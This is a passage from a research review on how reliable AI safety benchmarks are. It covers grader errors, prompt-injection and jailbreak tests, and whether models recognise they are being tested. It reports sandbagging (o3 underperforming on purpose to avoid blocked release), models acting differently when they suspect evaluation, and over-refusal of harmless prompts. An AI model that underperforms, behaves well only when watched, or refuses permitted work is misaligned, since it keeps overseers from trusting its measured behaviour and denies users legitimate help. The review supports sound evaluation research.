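Newer results support a narrower version of the 2024 claim. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another. But privacy and unsafe behaviour scores correlated negatively with ability, so a developer couldn't raise them simply by building a more capable model.

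Wang and colleagues found that the scoring rule can determine whether a test tracks ability. One benchmark they audited, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe, correlated at only 0.16, even though it was calculated from the same answers.

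They also measured behaviour directly, in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. General knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with good behaviour across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40, after they added newer models. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 with a similar expansion. Chance could explain either change. These results give little support to the idea that safety benchmarks generally just measure ability. The concern applies best to exam-like tests, and developers can check any test by reporting its correlation with ability.

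### Whether safety tests agree with one another

If safety were one property, models that did well on one safety test would tend to do well on others. Wang and colleagues tested this on four agent-safety benchmarks, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels records of agent behaviour | It tells safe records from unsafe ones |
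| InjecAgent | Uses tools that return hidden instructions | It doesn't follow them |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks with several steps | It completes little of the harmful work |
| AgentDojo | Does office tasks while attackers plant instructions | It doesn't follow them, and finishes the task |

Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison. The other three benchmarks ranked the models quite differently from one another. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

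Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and had the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labelled nearly every safe record unsafe. Inability may explain part of its AgentHarm result, because that benchmark scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. This small model also produced many invalid outputs on InjecAgent.

R-Judge's main score has a separate flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct (precision). A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that are unsafe, π. Its F1 is therefore

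2π / (1 + π)

Labelling every record unsafe would give an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The audit also shows that comparing only a few models can easily mislead. Across the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging records fairly and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation disappeared when the researchers included 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

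The one case of convergence was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which had a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. The 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), and it would include zero if the two models with no AgentHarm result had scored very well on it. Both tests also use graders from the same company, so a shared grader error could inflate the agreement. Still, the correlation is reasonable evidence that AgentHarm measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, which the jailbreak test also measures. AgentHarm's correlation with good behaviour in the blackmail scenarios was only 0.13, so an AgentHarm score is weak evidence of what a model does when nobody has asked for harm.

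Li and colleagues report even less agreement between the rankings of 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. Kendall's W, which is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because InjecAgent hardly separates the models. Of the 11 with complete results, ten had no successful attacks against them and the other had one in 50 tests. The AgentDojo results are also odd, because attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but never did against the same models on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection.

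Li and colleagues' explanation is that capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, but this doesn't account for why the agents ignored planted instructions on InjecAgent. The test set-up may also contain an error. If someone had recorded the AgentDojo scores backwards, for instance, correcting them would turn the study's strongest disagreement, a correlation of −0.53 with ODCV-Bench, into a correlation of 0.53. The audit by Wang and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways, even though its models are older.

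### Agreement that comes from the format

Desai and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale, among tests in which the model gives a single reply. They grouped benchmarks by the property each is meant to measure, and left out eight because almost every model did well on them or their results depended on answer formatting. Results usually agreed between ability tests with the same label but often didn't between safety tests, and some pairs of tests for refusal or bias had correlations near or below zero.

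Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When format meant only whether a language model graded the test, subject made no detectable difference. This comparison can't fully separate format from subject, because most refusal tests use free-text answers graded by a model. But one multiple-choice refusal test gave rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of other refusal tests, which suggests that format has an effect of its own.

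Bias tests showed something similar. A benchmark's gender bias scores agreed more with its own racial bias scores than with another benchmark's gender bias scores. If the gender bias scores mainly measured a model's attitude to gender, they should have agreed more with each other.

The clearest case of a safety score that may measure something else is accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

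As Desai and colleagues point out, weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are badly designed. Words like "bias" and "privacy" cover many different behaviours, and good tests of different behaviours needn't agree. But someone who reads only the label won't know which behaviour the score describes.

### One refusal score, several behaviours

Refusing harmful requests seems more likely to be a single measurable property, since developers train models specifically to do it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looks for this property in HELM Safety, a public ranking from Stanford University that combines several benchmarks.

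Four of HELM Safety's datasets test refusal. In three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so they barely distinguished the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% and still separated them. Researchers call a test saturated when it barely distinguishes models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

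If a single tendency to refuse explained the HarmBench results, one number per model, together with each prompt's difficulty, should predict which prompts the model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to part of the results from 81 language models on 398 prompts, then predicted the rest. The best statistical model with one number per language model gave the actual results a typical probability of about 72%. Using three numbers, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, raised this to about 77%.

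Separating the types of prompt improved predictions modestly, but did so in every split of the data. The copyright prompts differed most from the others. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. With the copyright prompts removed, separating the direct requests from the longer scenarios still improved predictions slightly. Scores on those two types had a correlation of 0.785, so their average is probably adequate for a rough ranking.

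Including the copyright prompts in the overall score can hide a large difference in safety between models. Suppose one model refuses all 298 of the other prompts but reproduces all 100 copyrighted texts, while a second refuses all 100 copyright prompts but complies with 100 of the dangerous ones. Both score 75% (298 of 398), but few people would consider them equally safe.

Combining different behaviours in one score can also make comparisons between companies misleading. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall refusal score, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. When they matched the models separately on each of the three types of prompt, only one difference remained. This suggests the combined score produced many of the apparent differences, although matching on the separate scores could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

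### Refusals that depend on wording

A model can also pass a refusal test by reacting to alarming words. Many test prompts state their harmful purpose openly, whereas a person with bad intentions has reason to phrase the request blandly. Suppose one person tells the shop's agent to "steal the customer database", and another asks it to "copy the customer table to this address for the quarterly check". A model that reacts mainly to the word "steal" refuses the first request and carries out the second, although the result is the same. It might also refuse a harmless request to kill a frozen process on the server.

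*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this weakness makes refusal a poor foundation for agent safety. A model trained to react to surface cues blocks harmless actions and misses dangerous ones that lack those cues. Refusal is also all or nothing, while the safe course is usually to do the task within limits. If the shop asks its agent to find out why an order failed, refusing doesn't help, and the agent should investigate without opening unrelated customer records.

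XSTest measures how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, while the other models they tested refused at most 15%. All of the models refused at least 83% of openly harmful prompts, so a test that used only those would hardly have separated the cautious models from those that could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

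In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A refusal score therefore partly measures a general readiness to refuse. This doesn't seem to apply equally to every test. AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with false refusals on XSTest (−0.01), though with only 17 models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

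A test can show whether a model reacts to harm or to wording only if it varies the two separately. Besides the obvious cases, it needs harmful requests in bland language and harmless requests in alarming language. A model that reacts to wording will answer the first kind and refuse the second.

### What a narrow score can support

Safety benchmarks can rank models differently and still be useful, just as an eye test and a blood pressure reading can rank patients differently without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that disagreement among their four benchmarks doesn't make any of them invalid, because they target different behaviours. However, a developer who chooses a model by one score might have chosen a different model by another.

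Validity is therefore a property of each claim based on a score, and the same score can support one claim well and another poorly. A high AgentHarm score supports the claim that a model rarely completes harmful tasks that a user requests. It doesn't show whether the model refused or failed, or whether it would resist instructions planted in a web page. HarmBench can support a claim about direct requests if its users report results for those prompts separately. If the shop mainly worries about customer records, a test of how the model handles them is more useful to it than a broad safety ranking, even if other safety tests give different results.

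But people tend to make broad claims from narrow scores, even when a benchmark's creators warn against it. BBQ includes questions with clear answers, which its creators present only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that developers, including Google DeepMind, often still reported results on the clear-answer questions as a measure of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies published with a new model.

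## How much of a safety score comes from the grader and the test software?

A large part of a safety score often comes from the grader and the test software. In several recent experiments, changing the grader or its instructions moved a model's score by 20 percentage points or more, and some changes reversed which of two models looked safer. Such changes usually preserve large differences between models, but often not small ones.

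### From a run to a score

Suppose the online shop wants to know how often its agent reveals one customer's details to another. To get a percentage, the shop has to make a choice at each of five stages.

| Stage | The shop's choice | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | 200 requests written by its staff | Requests taken from real customer messages |
| Settings | The agent's usual instructions | The same instructions plus a privacy reminder |
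| Output | The agent's final reply | The full record, including tool calls |
| Grader | A language model | An employee |
| Aggregation | Share of runs with a leak | Share of requests that cause a leak at least once in ten runs |

None of these choices is wrong, but they can produce very different numbers. If an agent leaks details in 5% of runs, the shop would report 5% with its own aggregation method but up to 40% with the alternative.

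The grader is especially hard to get right. The GAP benchmark graded tool calls with fixed rules, but a written reply can reveal an address in more ways than any list of rules could cover. Tests of written replies therefore usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs.

### How judges do on jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters. The researchers attacked four open models with five jailbreak methods, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or above counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four published judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time.

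On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. For harmful requests made without a jailbreak, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

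These figures describe judges on hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's results, so a judge's accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher. The labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with them without necessarily being wrong. The hard cases still matter, because a reported attack success rate counts only flagged responses.

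A judge's errors add up when an attacker can try many times. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes, and succeeds if the judge flags any of the responses. Over 10,000 tries, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one, even if the model refused every time.

To correct for this, the study multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least. This correction may be too large. If precision is 30% and an attack produces five flagged responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

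### Correcting the reported rate

A more general correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It needs two facts about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The reported rate combines correct and false flags:

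reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge flags 30% of replies as leaks, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The true rate is then (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. In 1,000 replies, the judge correctly flags 180 of the 200 real leaks and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 harmless replies, for a total of 300 flags. Multiplying the 30% flag rate by the judge's precision (180/300, or 60%) would give 18%, because it leaves out the 20 leaks the judge missed.

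This judge would report a 15% leak rate even for an agent that never leaked anything. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the shop halved the true rate from 20% to 10%, the reported rate would fall only from 30% to 22.5%. Above a true rate of 60%, the judge reports too few leaks.

The shop can estimate the two error rates by having employees label some replies that the judge has also graded. With 1,000 runs and 100 labelled examples each of leaks and harmless replies, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 10% to 28%. More runs would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. The shop should label nearly three harmless replies for every leak, according to their rule for dividing the labels.

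The shop might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If employees graded 200 randomly chosen runs themselves and found 40 leaks, the interval would be about 15% to 26%. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. With a fixed number of human labels, using them directly gave a more precise estimate than using them to correct any of the seven judges assessed. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better than human labels alone.

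### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled examples as in the test, but the true rate of leaks can differ. The shop can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a set in which half the replies are leaks, then use those figures for an agent that rarely leaks.

That assumption can easily fail after an update changes how the agent writes. If specificity drops from 0.85 to 0.80 and the shop keeps using the old figure, a true rate of 20% comes out as 25%. The same mistake causes a larger error with a weaker judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60 on the labelled examples but specificity is 0.55 in the test, the formula gives 40%, twice the true rate. The error is larger because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge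 and 0 for one that guesses at random.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead a tester who is comparing two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's apparent lead under each method.

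| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The usual correction made the wrong answer more extreme, and its interval excluded the true value. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++, which relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, ranked the right model higher but overstated its lead about threefold.

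Checking the error rates first helps but isn't enough. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between them, but the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded a tie. These tests measured correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same when the judge grades harm.

In the jailbreak results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy changed with the attack and the model, which suggests that safety tests often violate the assumption. When a judge is close to guessing, J is close to zero and no version of the formula can recover the true rate.

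### Changing the judge's instructions

A judge can grade the same responses differently depending on how testers phrase its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each set to grade the same responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions, without changing their structure or their description of the judge's role, moved that share by up to 20 percentage points.

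DeepSeek ranked as the least safe model under all 12 versions, while models in the middle swapped places. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where measured harm varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, so the versions largely agreed on topics such as chemical weapons and cybercrime. Zhang had no human labels, so cannot tell which version was right.

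### Swapping the prompts and the graders

A benchmark usually has its own prompts and its own grader, so two benchmarks can disagree because of either. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two by using the graders from five benchmarks to score responses to all five sets of prompts. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt once, and every grader scored that same answer.

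Changing the grader typically moved scores more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 points across graders and 9.9 across prompt sets. But the grader mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Each grader combined a judge model, its instructions, a scale and a threshold, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

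The graders required different evidence of harm. The grader for ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks, treats almost any answer as unsafe, and it flagged 97.4% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts. JailbreakBench's grader, which looks for specific harmful details, flagged about 12% of the same answers. The researchers left the ForbiddenQuestions grader out when they compared rankings because it flagged nearly everything.

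With the other four graders, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest of the 13, and two models altered to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. Ranks changed more in the middle, especially for models adapted for a specialist field, including a finance model that moved nine places.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with its own rankings for other harms. This is poor evidence of construct validity, and it should worry the online shop, which cares most about privacy. The privacy rankings differ partly because graders disagree about whether, for example, explaining how criminals exploit a data breach counts as harmful help.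 But the categories were matched only by name, so some benchmarks may have covered different kinds of privacy.

### Settings that change the ranking

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, left the benchmarks alone and changed how they ran them. They tested three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on five benchmarks and varied four settings:

- the wording of the prompt template (four versions);
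- the randomness of the model's output (three levels);
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five);
- the scoring method, which either extracted an answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities it gave to fixed options.

There were 612 valid combinations of model, benchmark and settings. Four of the benchmarks allowed free-text answers. On BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, the settings explained at least as much of the variation in free-text scores as the choice of model did. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, the choice of model explained more.

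The researchers limit this result to three small models, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and one fixed sample of about 295 questions per benchmark. They treat the comparison as a rough guide because between 41% and 54% of the variation came from interactions, such as a template that helps one model and hurts another. The three models are also similar in size, so differences between them may explain little of the variation. Adding a much safer model would increase the share explained by the choice of model without making the settings any less important.

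On XSTest, an evaluator could produce all six rankings of the three models by changing the settings, or five of the six excluding the highest level of randomness. On TruthfulQA, one pair of models ranked in the less common order in 48% of the set-ups. That fell to 36% when Li, Fan and Zhuang used only free-text answers, and to zero when they used only the probabilities of fixed options. Some of the apparent instability therefore came from mixing these two measurements.

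Different software packages can make that kind of switch without the user noticing. Three popular packages gave the same Qwen model, with nominally the same settings, scores that differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ. One package compared the full text of each answer, for example, while another compared the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling alone is unlikely to produce gaps that large.

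In tests of prompt injection, the score can also depend on where testers plant the instructions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) gave 13 models the same malicious text, in a tool's output in some tests and in the tool's description in others. Ranking the models by the worse of their two results, instead of by tool output alone, changed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs of models.

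### What the software shows the guardrail

Test software can also make a guardrail look better by giving it information it wouldn't have in real use. Attackers often disguise a harmful request, for instance as a programming puzzle. A guardrail in a live product receives only the disguised version, but the test software usually also has the original and may pass it to the guardrail.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads text, on both disguised requests and the originals. It blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 when it read the disguised versions and 98 when it read the originals, where the attacks' success rate fell to 1%. The largest apparent benefit of another defence, which rechecks the model's answers, shrank from 63 points to 3 once the test used only what the attacker had sent.

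Even careful testers can make this mistake. The published code for the second defence has only one prompt field, which can't hold both versions, so anyone who uses the code as written repeats the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in four other published test harnesses.

A realistic test can still overstate a guardrail's effect if it credits every refusal to the guardrail. With the disguised requests, WildGuard produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals, and the models behind it produced the rest. Testers can tell the two apart without extra work because a blocked request returns a fixed message. Measuring the guardrail's effect still requires comparing results with and without it, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway.

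### When attack success rates are comparable

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), comparing attack success rates is justified when the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

One published comparison did not meet the first condition. It reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established one. But the new method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any one of them worked, while the older method's figure was based on a single response per request. An attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

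Repeating a request can work nearly as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high level of randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, although it used a different judge.

The second condition applies to the prompts as well as the judge. Some of the requests that study treated as harmful were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety.

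A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look less safe, because it makes different mistakes on each. Suppose both systems give harmful responses to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, it reports an attack success rate of 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system, it reports 60%.

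A change of judge can reverse the order of two real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study that graded its results in two ways:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku was safer by the fixed rules but much less safe by ChatGPT's verdicts. Sonnet's rate hardly changed, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about Haiku. If both judges graded the same attacks, they gave different verdicts on at least 40% of those against Haiku. People could read a sample of the disputed responses to find out which judge was more accurate.

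## Can a test be trusted when the model may recognise it?

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about real use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Recent models often recognise tests, but how far this changes their behaviour is much less clear. Experimental results differ on both the direction and the size of the effect.

### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

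Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. Researchers use the term for three things they measure. A model may detect a test, meaning that its answers or internal activity can be used to tell tests from real use. It may say that it is being tested, either in its reply or in the reasoning it writes first. It may also behave differently because it recognises the test.

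Only a change in behaviour biases the result. Suppose the online shop's agent reads customer records in 40% of real tasks, where it never suspects a test. On similar test tasks,

test result = real rate − (share of tests recognised × drop in the rate when it recognises one)

If the agent recognises 96% of the tests but acts as usual, the shop still measures 40%. If recognition cuts the agent's rate in those tests from 40% to 10%, the shop measures about 11%. An agent that recognises 5% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those would score 38%. A low recognition rate therefore limits the bias, but there may be no bias even when the rate is high.

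Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI gave its o3 model a question-and-answer test in which the model found out that a high score would block its release. The share of runs in which it reasoned about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% at a late stage of its main training to 54.5% in the released version. Misaligned actions, which in this test meant deliberately underperforming, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model that underperformed in this way on a test of a dangerous skill would seem safer than it was.

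### How often models recognise tests

In 96% of runs of one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is the highest recent figure, and it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

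Other published figures are lower, partly because they count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 gave 43%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives 29% for an earlier model, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* gives two very different figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

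| Model | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests it correctly identified as tests | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which it privately considered that it might be under test | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one AISI test in which it considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% |

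The 96% includes passing thoughts that may have had no effect, while the 43% is meant to count only cases where awareness mattered. To identify those cases, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores how strongly awareness connects to a concrete choice. By the same measure, the rate was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, so it seems to be rising. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2's choices safer or less safe, or by how much.

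A model's awareness of being tested can grow without anyone training for it. During o3's main training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

How often a model suspects a test during testing also needs to be compared with how often it does so in real use, because a model that suspects tests everywhere has no reason to behave differently in an actual test. OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These are different models from Mythos 5.2, and staff counted only cases they had confirmed by hand. But the gap is so large that models probably suspect tests far more often when they are in one.

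*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being under test so often. That decision is reasonable if nobody knows how much the awareness affects behaviour. An evaluator with an estimate of the effect might be able to correct for it.

### Looking for awareness inside the model

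A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe looks for a direction in those numbers that separates two kinds of text. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. The probe's score for a new prompt with activations a is then

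score = a · v

A higher score means that the prompt looks more like real use to the model.

The researchers tried this on six open models, using real chats and prompts from an honesty test. At the best layer of each model, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way, so the result isn't just a general property of activations. But real chats and honesty tests also differ in subject and style, and that comparison doesn't rule out that the probe detects those differences.

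In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then varied the prompts' format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Gemma had been classifying by format, so it correctly labelled over 90% of test prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in the same format.

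Part of the apparent awareness is therefore sensitivity to layout. If an agent behaves better whenever it sees an exam-style question, an exam-style test will still overstate its safety, whether or not the agent has any concept of a test. But testers can change the layout, which makes the problem easier to fix.

Nayan and colleagues also report that probes still separated tests from real use almost perfectly after rewording pushed the models' own answers below chance. A model's activations can therefore contain information that its answers don't reflect. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues found almost no link between a prompt's probe score and whether the model mentioned a test in its response. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than for a random direction.

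### When awareness and refusal go together

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examines whether it matters what a model thinks a test is for. The researchers ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model mention a test. Another model then sorted the runs by the content of Qwen3-32B's reasoning.

| What the reasoning mentions | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
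|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as willingness to refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

On the same requests, the model complied 32 percentage points more often in runs where it mentioned a test of ability than in runs where it mentioned a test of safety. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 points when the researchers also altered the model's activations to make test awareness less or more likely. A single awareness rate combines both kinds of mention, so a model's refusal rate could change a lot while its awareness rate stayed the same.

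In the table, the model refused more often when it mentioned either kind of test than when it mentioned none, though only slightly more often when it mentioned a test of ability. This doesn't support Zhuang and Aranguri's claim that the two kinds of awareness have opposite relationships with refusal.

If mentioning a test caused all of the extra refusals, it would raise the overall refusal rate on these requests by nine or ten percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, because a blatantly dangerous request may lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse. To isolate the effect of suspecting a test, researchers have to change whether the model suspects one while keeping the request the same.

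### Prefilled reasoning

One way to do this is to write part of the model's reasoning for it. Zhuang and Aranguri took a run that mentioned no test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue 50 times. They did this for 52 requests with 11 different remarks. Ten of the 11 shifted compliance in the direction the researchers had predicted. In their main comparison, compliance differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse.

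The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its results section, the safety remarks made the model comply more, but according to its discussion, the ability remarks led to fewer refusals. A mix-up between compliance and refusal in the results section would explain this and make the experiment consistent with the table above.

The experiment also compared each remark with a general one, "The user is testing me", rather than with the original reasoning. It therefore shows that the supposed purpose of a test affects behaviour, but not how the model would behave if it were not thinking about a test.

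Removing a model's awareness that it is being tested is harder than adding it. When researchers cut the model's reasoning just before a sentence about a test and let it continue, it wrote a similar remark 66% of the time. The request itself seems to prompt the suspicion, so deleting one sentence doesn't remove it.

### Matched prompts

Another approach is to give the model the same task twice and change only a line about whether it is a test. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, and with 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response.

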